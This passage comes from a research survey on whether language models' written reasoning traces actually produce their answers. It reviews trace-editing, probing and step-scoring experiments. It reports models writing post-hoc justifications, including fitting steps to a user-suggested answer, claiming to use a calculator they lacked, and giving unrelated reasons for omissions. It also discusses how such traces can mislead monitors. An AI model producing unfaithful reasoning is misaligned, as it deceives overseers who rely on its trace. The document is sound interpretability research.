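On the causal accounts of implementation, the shifted Catalan list can be the computation even though a reader would misunderstand it. Those accounts require a mapping from the written numbers to the steps, but it doesn't have to be the obvious one. "Subtract ten" is simple, we can choose it before running the program, and it works for every Catalan number. It also predicts the effect of an intervention. If we change 24 to 25, the program treats the number as 15 instead of 14, so it should write 54 next and report 44. If it took the written numbers at face value, it would write 1,024 next.

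Philosophers who think computation requires representation can accept this too, since 24 represents 14 for this program. The tokens carry the computation, and only the ordinary reading of them is wrong. This matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its trace, because the trace could be essential to the answer and still mislead them. Anyone who claims that a trace is the computation should therefore say how they are reading it.

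If any code were allowed, the triviality problem would return. "Subtract ten" avoids the problem because someone could apply it without knowing what a Catalan number is.

A row of dots doesn't contain the computation, whatever code is used to read it. The row is the same whether the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten or carbon, so nobody could recover 74 from one row and 6 from the other without looking at the hidden states. The model may still need the dots to get the right answer. The special tokens in the multiplication traces change with the digits and carries, so they could count as the computation, although nobody can read them without the code.

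## Does the answer change when a written step is changed?

Researchers usually test whether a model uses the steps it writes by altering those steps and checking whether the answer changes. They have cut traces short, changed numbers in them, overwritten their hidden states and inserted sentences the model never wrote. Usually some answers change and many don't, and the unchanged answers are hard to interpret.

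### Cutting, spoiling and rewording a trace

Lanham and colleagues ran several such experiments in 2023, using the same 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests as in their experiment with dots. The traces averaged four sentences. In one experiment, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the trace from there.

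In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

The table shows roughly how often damaging the trace changed the answer, averaged over the places where the damage could begin. The last column shows how much an undamaged trace helped.

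| Test | Trace cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy gained from a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 15.3 points |
| Logic problems | 26% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Completing a text | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 11% | 20% | 4.4 |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 0.8 |

An answer can depend on the trace even when the trace doesn't make it more likely to be right. On the logic problems, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

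The team also had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words, at least for the model tested.

A changed answer is not always good evidence that the model needed the missing steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model received all or part of its own trace for each of 100 additions. It got 89% right with the complete trace and only 19% with two-thirds of it. But the correct answer was less likely after two-thirds of the trace than after one-third. An unfinished addition may lead a model to give a subtotal as its answer, so cutting a trace can make the correct answer less likely even if the model didn't need the missing steps.

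### A measure that partly tracked accuracy

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure: how often a model gave the same answer with a trace as without one. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often with larger models and with easier sums. The team concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

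*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found similar trends under some conditions. But some of the weakest models tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. A model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it appears to ignore its reasoning. When the researchers reordered the options between the two runs, the rate of matching answers fell by as much as 73 percentage points.

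Strong models, by contrast, often give the same answer with and without a trace because both answers are correct. If a model is right 95% of the time in both cases, its two answers must agree at least 90% of the time, however it uses the trace. When the options were reordered, the rate of matching answers had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy.

The measure does say something about whether a model needs its trace, but not whether the model used the trace when it had one.

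### Changing one number in an addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested single steps. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They chose a task of middling difficulty, which the model might be able to do without writing, so that it could have a second route to the answer. They wrote out 256 additions in one fixed format, based on how the model usually sets out its working. In that format, 214 + 352 becomes:

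214 + 300 = 514, 514 + 50 = 564, 564 + 2 = 566. So the sum is 566.

The trace then repeats the sum once more before the model gives its answer. If the second 514 is changed to 614, a model that adds the written numbers should write 664 next. Kang and colleagues made changes like this at five steps and counted how often the next number was the one that followed from the change. This happened 39.3% of the time on average, but only 21.1% of the time for the second addition, the one in this example.

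When Kang and colleagues changed the final sum just before "So the sum is", the model copied the changed number only about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one. They conclude that in at least half of the cases the model had already worked out its answer independently of the trace. But "564 + 2" was still in the trace, so the model could have recalculated the original sum, 566, from that.

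An experiment in their appendix makes the low rates look quite different. The number 514 appears twice in the working, once as a result and once as the start of the next addition. The team changed each copy separately and then both together:

| What they changed | Next sum matched the change |
|---|---|
| First copy only | 9.4% |
| Second copy only | 21.1% |
| Both copies | 100% |

The same thing happened at the end of the trace. When the researchers changed only the last statement of the sum, the model always gave the original answer, but when they changed the last two, it gave the changed answer 99.2% of the time.

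So the model uses the written number, but the trace contains that number in two places. Changing one copy leaves the other intact and makes the trace contradict itself, which the model's own traces presumably seldom do. Kang and colleagues infer that when the copies disagree, the model usually goes back to the numbers in the question, and they call this a clear case of justifying an answer. It could equally be a sensible way to resolve a contradiction, and it is little evidence of what the model does when the copies agree.

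With both copies changed, the trace contains the false statement 214 + 300 = 614, yet the model went on to 664. The 100% result therefore suggests that, at that step, the model reacted to a mismatch between two copies but not to a wrong sum.

The 39.3% also depends on the instructions and the model. With other instructions, and with a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, most steps followed the change almost always or almost never. In the original format, the model often gave substantial probability to both the original and the changed number, so counting only its top choice hides cases where both routes were active.

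### What the model writes after the edit

In the next experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit. Two of them labelled 60 continuations by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072. They found four kinds:

| What the model did | By hand | By Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: pointed out the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: carried the error into a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
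| Recovery: added a step that made up for the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: carried the error along, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 continuations came from only five additions, so the second column is probably the better guide to the shares.

Kang and colleagues count correction and follow-through as signs of reasoning, and recovery and override as signs of justification. Override is the most convincing of these signs. In one trace, the working for 148 + 753 arrives at 601, but the model then answers 901, which it can't have got by following the line above.

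Cases where the model recovers from an edit are harder to interpret. After an edit turned 252 + 100 into 252 + 500, the model continued with "− 325" and reached 427, the right answer to 252 + 175. It could have worked backwards from an answer it had already computed, but it could also have found 325 by subtracting 175, which was in the question, from 500. Either way, it had to take the planted 500 into account.

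These categories show a flaw in the earlier test with added mistakes. Checking only the final answer can't distinguish correction from override, because both end in the right answer. It also separates correction from follow-through, which ends in a wrong answer, even though both may come from a model that uses its steps. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners* that correct answers surprisingly often follow incorrect traces, and incorrect answers follow correct ones. A correct answer after an incorrect trace is ambiguous in the same way, since the model may have ignored the error or repaired it.

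### Does a correction mean the trace is idle?

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes the stricter view that if the model recovers the right answer in any way, the written trace did not determine the output. The paper still distinguishes three outcomes: silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. Its method changes a step, deletes everything after it and makes the model continue from there. This avoids a weakness of tests that show the model a complete damaged trace and ask for the answer in a new turn, where the model can solve the problem again.

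Requiring the answer to change is too strict when the model corrects the edited step. A model that writes "112 + 100 = 812? Wait" must have read the 812 to flag it as an error. If it then calculates 212 from the written 112 and 100 and uses that result in later steps, the trace is again the computation that produces the answer. In causal abstraction, checking is an extra arrow in the causal model of the trace, and a hypothesis that omits it will make wrong predictions about the effects of edits.

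However, a model may correct an edited step even if it doesn't use its steps to reach the answer. Kang and colleagues point out that it may already have the final answer and notice only that the edited line won't lead there. It would then write the same "Wait", so we can't tell from the text which happened. It helps to choose a problem the model can't solve without writing. The model then has no finished answer to compare the line with, so a successful correction must come from working through the steps again. Three-digit addition is a poor choice because the model may know the sum in advance.

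The two readings also predict different results for a second edit. After the model corrects 812 to 212, an experimenter could change every copy of 212 to 312. A model that computes its answer from the written steps should continue from 312 unless it detects this error too, while a model with a stored answer should keep returning to that answer.

### How an edit can switch the model to another route

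Kang and colleagues then looked for signs that the edit had changed how the model worked. They focused on the second addition, where only 21.1% of edits had the predicted effect.

Kang and colleagues first left the text unchanged and replaced the hidden state at the number, one layer at a time, with the hidden state from a run where the changed number was correct. Replacements at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the changed sum, while earlier or later ones mostly produced the original. They suggest that the early layers detect that an edited number is out of place, and that a replacement made after those layers goes undetected. Replacements in the last layers come too late to affect the sum.

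There is another possible explanation for the middle layers, which is that the copied hidden state already contained the next sum.

The second experiment avoids this problem by editing the text. It controls the attention pattern, the set of weights that determines how much each position takes from each earlier one. The team recorded these patterns while the model worked on 20 other additions, then forced the model to use them on the edited traces.

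| Attention pattern | Sum matched the change |
|---|---|
| Model free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Forced, from other edited traces | 14.7% |
| Forced, from unedited traces | 73.3% |

The middle row is the control, which shows that forcing a pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. When the model was forced to read the edited trace as it reads an unedited one, it used the changed number in nearly three-quarters of cases. So on ordinary runs, the model probably gets the second sum largely from the number written just before it, and the edit makes it use information from elsewhere.

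This is preemption, with the question as the backup. The experiment is close to the test of freezing the backup route while removing the main one, but it fixes only the model's attention patterns and lets everything else change. The results were also less clear at other steps. With patterns from edited traces, the model often produced roughly random numbers at the first addition. At the first restatement of the final sum, forcing either kind of pattern made the model follow the edit less often than when its attention wasn't fixed. Kang and colleagues think that forced patterns do some general damage there, and that the original sum survives because the model can get it from more sources.

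They also subtracted a direction in the hidden states that other researchers had linked to backtracking, using it as a stand-in for doubt. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the direction was, on average, no stronger at edited numbers than at unedited ones, so the result doesn't explain how the model detects an edit.

If an edit leaves the answer unchanged, the step may still have produced the answer in the original run. An edit could also make an unimportant step look as if it mattered. Kang and colleagues cite work in which changing an unimportant part of a network had this effect by activating a dormant route.

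One remedy is to avoid edits that the model would never write itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) has the model rewrite a step many times and compares the answers that follow each version. Compared with this resampling, hand-made edits had small and unstable effects. The model may also restate a removed idea later, so the study keeps resampling until similar content stops appearing. Important planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects that a single deletion could easily have missed.

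### Scoring every step

Long traces from reasoning models contain many steps, and several groups have tried to score each one. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, propose a True-Thinking Score that tests both whether a step is necessary and whether it is sufficient. They change the numbers in a step slightly, stop the model there and measure the probability of the answer it gave after its full trace. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is

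TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|),

where N is the difference that the step makes when the earlier steps are intact, and S is the difference when they are damaged.

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 with every step intact and 0.88 with only this step changed, so N is 0.02. With the earlier steps damaged, the probability is 0.40 if this step is intact and 0.10 if it isn't, so S is 0.30. The score is 0.16. A test of necessity alone would have shown almost no effect, because the earlier steps keep the answer likely even when this one is changed.

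Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On a set of competition mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's traces, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Scores are very uneven. On harder problems, a seven-billion-parameter model's steps averaged around 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

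Calling a low-scoring step "decorative" overstates the evidence, mainly because the model has to answer straight after the step. After the first line of a long calculation, the model can't yet find the answer whether that line is right or wrong. The answer's probability is close to zero either way, so the line scores close to zero, even though every later line may depend on it. This would help to explain why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher. An intact step may also contradict earlier steps that have been damaged, and Kang and colleagues' model stopped relying on the edited number when there was a contradiction of this kind.

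The score does predict which steps a model can do without in a finished trace. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But the model may still have needed a deletable step to find the solution, as a mathematician may need attempts that the published proof leaves out.

Zhao and colleagues also found that they could make a model use or ignore a step. They took the average difference between the hidden states of high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to a damaged step that the model had been ignoring. On one set of problems, this turned a right answer into a wrong one in 55% of cases for a Qwen-based model, compared with 4% when they added a random direction instead. It also increased attention to the step. This fits the frozen-attention result, where the effect of the same text also depended on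 how the model processed it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, better handle steps that affect the answer only through later steps. They replace a step, have a model write several new continuations, and have another model mark each result. The step's score is 1 minus the average mark, so a step scores 0.25 if three of four continuations are valid. Removing low-scoring steps shortened traces for school-level word problems from about eight steps to two and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%, though the procedure had access to the right answers. A low score means that a solution exists without the step, but the original run may still have relied on it.

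*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced one step in a trace with a step of the same length from a different problem and kept the rest. At steps that a detector had flagged as performative, this changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Damaging a neighbouring or random step in the same trace lowered accuracy by only about two points. The flagged steps did matter less, but almost any single step was dispensable, so the experiment mostly shows that traces are redundant. It isn't strong evidence that the model wasn't using the flagged steps.

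### Replacing the hidden states of a trace

The measure in *Bypassing the Rationale* works inside the network. The researchers run a model on a prompt with a trace and on one without. At one layer, they overwrite the hidden states at the trace's tokens with hidden states from the run without a trace, and measure how far the log-probability of a given answer falls. Then they do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the trace. If the two falls are T and C, the "CoT Mediation Index" for that layer is

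(T − C) / (T + C),

or 0 if C is larger or both falls are tiny. Falls of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5.

The average index was low across models from the Phi, Qwen and DialoGPT families. Phi-mini-MoE-instruct had the highest, at 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B scored 0. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning increases a model's reliance on its trace.

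A low index doesn't show that a model bypassed its trace. By a middle layer, attention may already have copied the relevant information from the trace to other positions. Overwriting the trace's hidden states after that won't change the answer, even if the answer came entirely from the trace. Averaging over all layers makes the index even less reliable, because a model that reads its trace in only two of 36 layers will have a low average.

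The prompts are a bigger problem. The main results rest on 20 yes-or-no questions per model, and the "trace" consisted of facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset, not text the model had written. The researchers report a nearly total bypass on questions about common misconceptions, but those prompts contained only the line "Let's think step by step", with no reasoning for the model to bypass.

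A third test gave DialoGPT-large, a model built for conversation, 20 school-level word problems with written solutions. The index ranged from 0 to 0.868, and five problems scored 0. The researchers interpreted those five as cases where the model reached its answer another way, but it probably had no other way, because it gave the correct answer a probability of less than 1% on all 20 problems.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* whether a model uses the same internal features when it answers directly as when it answers after a trace. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They identify the features active at the answer in both runs, remove them from the direct run, and measure how much the answer's probability falls. In five models with 1.7 to 9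 billion parameters, the fall was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect.

A fall near zero gives little evidence that the shared features support the answer, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a possible sign of rationalisation. It could also mean that the model reaches the same answer in different ways with and without a trace, in which case the trace may help produce the answer. A large fall is also ambiguous, because the two runs share a question and an answer, so some of the shared features may just represent "option B". The study also includes only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, which leaves out those where the trace changed the answer.

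A null result on either measure doesn't show that the information is absent from the network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* makes this point in its appendix, after reporting two failed attempts to change how a model carries digits by altering its hidden states.

### Putting new reasoning into a trace

Replacing a whole chain of thought usually affects the answer much more than changing one number in it. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues gave models each other's traces on tasks where people disagree about the right label. The content of the trace accounted for 99% of the variance in final accuracy.

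Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a single thought at the start of a trace. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that the models almost always included. The inserted thought told the model to leave that item out, for either a hostile reason ("I hate human") or a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model then continued the trace and answered. With 100 samples per request, the item appeared in these percentages of answers:

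| Model | No inserted thought | Hostile reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

This is good evidence that text in a trace can control an answer. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning that models write themselves, because the inserted thought is an instruction that already contains the conclusion. The cases where the item stayed in the list are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 kept it fairly often, but it may still have used the trace, by considering the inserted thought and rejecting it later.

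*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) addresses part of the first problem. It replaced the traces of models that choose actions from images and instructions. Performance collapsed, but the models might only have been copying phrases such as "turn right" from the traces. The researchers then inserted plausible reasoning that led to a wrong decision, and performance fell about as far. They conclude that the models follow the reasoning's conclusion as well as its wording. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. It counts an intervention only if the model switches to a particular answer chosen in advance. This rules out cases where the change merely confuses the model, which can also lower accuracy.

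Hao and colleagues also asked each model afterwards why it had left the item out. When the inserted reason was hostile, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 5.1% of its replies, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. With plausible reasons, the rates rose to 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. When the models didn't mention the inserted reason, they usually gave an unrelated one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Asking a model whether it followed its trace therefore can't replace testing this by changing the trace.

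## Is the answer settled before the writing ends?

A reasoning model may write several pages before it answers. Researchers can look for the answer in the model's hidden states while it is still writing, instead of editing the text. If they find the answer early, the rest of the text may seem to play no part in producing it.

Researchers record a model's hidden states as it writes many traces, then train a probe on those states to predict the answer the model eventually gave. On a new question, the probe gives a probability for each possible answer after every token. The researchers compare these probabilities with what someone could tell from the text alone.

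### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, made this comparison for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly asks for facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

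- An attention probe combined the hidden states at all the tokens so far, having learned which tokens to weight most.
- Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the unfinished trace and named the option the model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no sign.

The attention probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces. A simpler probe that took one token at a time as input was right 32% of the time, barely above chance, so the information seems to be concentrated at particular tokens.

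On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure "performativity" as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises and how fast the monitor's does:

| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
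| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In one MMLU trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the final answer a probability of over 90% the whole time.

A large gap is unsurprising on questions that a model can answer without writing. The researchers told the monitor not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" when in doubt, so any trace that discusses the options before choosing one will produce a gap. The gap matters to anyone monitoring the model because it shows that the text doesn't reveal the likely answer, but the model may still use the written steps.

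The probe can also tell a program when to stop the model. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 give savings of 68% and 50%, with 97% of the original accuracy kept on each test. The answers came from the probe, not the model. These results show that the rest of the trace seldom changed the answer, but Boppana and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states to test whether the model was using what the probe found.

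### Written changes of mind

If a model writes "wait" while the probe's confidence stays high, the doubt looks staged. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained 2.0 of the marked events per hundred steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS-120B, the corresponding rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

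The abstract's claim that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large probe shifts is too strong, because the difference is about two to one. Harder questions could also produce both more doubt in the text and lower probe confidence, without either causing the other. The researchers therefore checked whether written changes and probe shifts occurred within ten steps of each other. The results varied with the model, the test and the size of the window.

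Individual traces can be more convincing. On a question about Python 3, the probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2 until DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the difference between the versions. The probe's prediction then changed to the new answer at about the same point as the text did.

### Final answer or next word?

A probe may find an answer only because the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several named candidates. They probed Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states at the token just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet named the right one. One probe predicted the next candidate named with 97% accuracy. Another predicted the final answer from the same hidden states with 22% accuracy, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

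The final answer did become readable later. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, and right 86% of the time one token before. Someone who looked only at the token just before the answer might think they had found the model's decision.

This doesn't explain away the results from *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues used the same kind of attention probe on Qwen3-8B as it answered MMLU questions, the probe could read the model's final answer much more easily than the option it would mention next. The final answer was readable even before the model had referred to any option by letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so the probe was probably not solving the questions itself. The two experiments differ in model, task and probe, and an attempt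 to separate these factors failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

### Steps flagged as performative

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tests nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems, using a logit lens, which needs no training. After each step, the researchers checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches their detectors flagged, 58% were "confabulated steps", where the two checks disagreed and the probability hardly changed.

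The definition doesn't require the model to have already chosen its answer, although the name suggests that it has. The text may also contain the answer before the lens detects it. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum value of 16, but the lens still gave 16 a probability of zero. The probability rose to one only at the next step, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

In a sample of 314 traces, the lens usually favoured the answer strongly during flagged steps, and the answer never changed. The researchers say genuine checking would sometimes have changed it. But they had selected steps where the probability moved by less than 0.02, which almost guarantees that the answer stays the same.

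They also cut traces at a flagged step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same trace. This comparison favours the flagged steps, because the researchers picked the flagged step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, while a random cut may come before the model has worked anything out. The advantage over a cut at a nearby step was 2.8 points overall, with no advantage on competition mathematics or GPQA-Diamond.

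The better evidence is the experiment described earlier, where replacing the text of flagged steps had no measurable effect on overall accuracy. But on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so some of the flagged steps there did matter.

The results for ProsQA, a set of puzzles about finding a path through a network, are the hardest to reconcile with an early decision. Models got almost none of these right without a trace and over 94% with one. Yet in one of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces, the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, with more than 30 steps still to come. Cutting such traces after the first step would test whether the model can already give that answer. If it can't, the lens is detecting something less than a usable answer, perhaps only a name that the model is likely to write soon.

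### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced which internal features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a particular step, which goes further than reading an answer from hidden states. They compared three cases.

In one example, the model found the square root of 0.64 by computing the square root of 64, as its text suggested. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. Its text described using a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. They think the answer was a guess, but their method doesn't capture everything in the network, so the model may have done some calculation they couldn't see.

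In the last case, the model had to find the same cosine and then multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Internally, the model divided 4 by 5 and then wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the written steps changed to reach those instead. In the square-root problem, a suggested answer had no such effect, and the model still found that the root of 64 was 8.

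In the cosine problem, the answer came first and the model chose a step to fit it. The model may still have used that step to produce its final answer. After writing 0.8, it may have multiplied by 5 to get 4, or it may have copied the 4 from the user. Changing 0.8 to 0.6 before the multiplication would help tell these apart, because a model that multiplies should answer 3.

These cases are good evidence that a model can work in each of these ways, but they don't show how often it does. The researchers chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they might find. They also couldn't explain why the model attended to the suggested answer, because their method doesn't trace what determines attention.

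### Predictable answers can depend on later steps

Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 408, then checks the answer by dividing 408 by 24 and getting 17. A probe could read 408 before, during and after the check. The check changes nothing because the answer is right, but if the model had first written 418, the check might have led it to correct the mistake. The final answer can therefore depend on a check even when we can predict that the check will succeed.

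We could test this by changing 408 to 418 just before the check, then running the model with and without the check. If the model corrects the answer only when it can check, the check affects the final answer. As with other edits, this works best with a product the model can't work out internally.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only traces that led to an answer the model couldn't give correctly without them. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, made the model answer, and found that its confidence often rose sharply at a single sentence. On average, this happened 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the test. After that, the model's answer usually stayed the same. The researchers call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without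 affecting it.

Their own stress test gives a reason to doubt that label. They changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on hard competition problems by up to five and had the model answer again. The table shows how often it kept its original answer:

| Numbers changed | Before the jump in confidence | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, though when the researchers altered its numbers, they also removed everything after the jump, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they changed half of the later numbers, 28% of answers also changed. The model could still respond to the later text, which had given it no reason to change its answer in the original runs. Scalena and colleagues caution against calling this text useless, because they measured the answer the model would give if forced to stop,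 and the model may have reconsidered that answer if it had continued.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

As in the equality puzzle, a model may not use the information a probe finds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites studies that recovered the correct answer from a model's hidden states even though the model wrote a wrong one. The way to test whether a model uses an early answer is again to change that answer inside the network.

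Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this with five models of up to nine billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions. They took the hidden states just before the trace began and calculated

w = (average before a "yes") − (average before a "no").

A new hidden state's alignment with w predicted the final answer well on three of the four sets. The exception was a set of logic problems, where the trace usually helped most. The researchers then added multiples of w to the hidden states while the model wrote. This reversed more answers than adding a random vector of the same size. For example, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible now wrote that he was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

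This shows that the direction can influence the answer, but Cox and colleagues added it at every token, including those where the model stated its answer. The direction may therefore have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" only at the end. They suggest switching it off before the model states its answer. If the answer still changes, the influence must have come through the reasoning, either in the text or in its hidden states. Restoring the original reasoning text as well would separate those two routes. In the one reasoning model they tried, the method rarely changed the answer.

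An interchange intervention would be a more precise test. Researchers could replace the hidden states that hold the early answer with those from a run with a different early answer, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the final answer changes to match. The timing of the swap matters. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words, and replaced the state that held a middle result with one from another problem. This produced the other problem's answer in 90% of cases at the start of the reasoning, but in only 0.5% by the fifth vector. A late swap alone would have suggested that the model never used the middle result, when it had probably already passed it on.

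### Can later text overturn an early answer?

An answer that the model can already use may still change. In one task, Cox and colleagues asked models to spot anachronisms in statements about history. The probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before the trace began, and in most cases the models did about as well without a trace as with one. But when the researchers replaced a correct trace with a misleading one, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

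The models could therefore reach an answer early and still change it in response to later text. Whether a particular answer was already settled depends on what the model might have written next. Researchers could test this by stopping a trace where the probe's confidence becomes high and having the model continue it many times. The answer was settled in practice if every continuation ends in it, and still open if some don't. Even a settled answer might change if researchers inserted a contrary argument at that point.

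## Can a trace be needed for the answer and still omit what shaped it?

A trace may leave out something that influenced the answer because the model already had its answer and wrote the trace to justify it. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued this in 2025, adding that if a model can't do a task without its trace, the reasoning that matters will show up in the text. Bürger and colleagues object that a model may need its trace for one part of a task but not for another.

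### Four levels of necessity

Their example is a model that diagnoses patients from symptoms, laboratory results and details such as age. Suppose we want to know whether the trace shows that the patient's age influenced the diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example |
|---|---|---|
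| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without writing. |
| 1 | Reaching the diagnosis | The model has to convert the laboratory results into familiar units in writing, but it can then take age into account in a single forward pass. |
| 2 | Processing age | Age slightly biases the written reasoning, so the model can't add its influence separately. |
| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row devoted mainly to age | The model has to reason at length about what the patient's age implies. |

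At Level 1, the model can't have settled on the diagnosis before writing, but the trace may contain only the unit conversion. Even at the highest level, the text might not mention age, because the levels describe only what the network has to compute.

### Measuring an influence that the trace leaves out

To show that a trace omits an influence, we first have to show that there was one. Suppose a model gives a certain diagnosis in 50% of runs when the prompt states the patient's sex, and in 30% of runs when researchers delete that information. In 100 runs with the information, the model gives the diagnosis 50 times. Other information and chance produced the diagnosis in only 30 of 100 runs without it, so Bürger and colleagues assume that they account for at most 30 of the 50. The patient's sex must then have influenced at least 20 of them, or 40%. In symbols,

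R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁ = (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.40,

where p₁₁ is how often the model gives the diagnosis with the factor in the prompt, p₀₁ is how often it does so without the factor, and the model writes a trace in both cases. If the factor makes the diagnosis less frequent, R is 0. Epidemiologists call this quantity the excess fraction.

The next step is to count how many of the traces that led to the diagnosis used the patient's sex in their reasoning. If 4% did, the score is

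M = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1.

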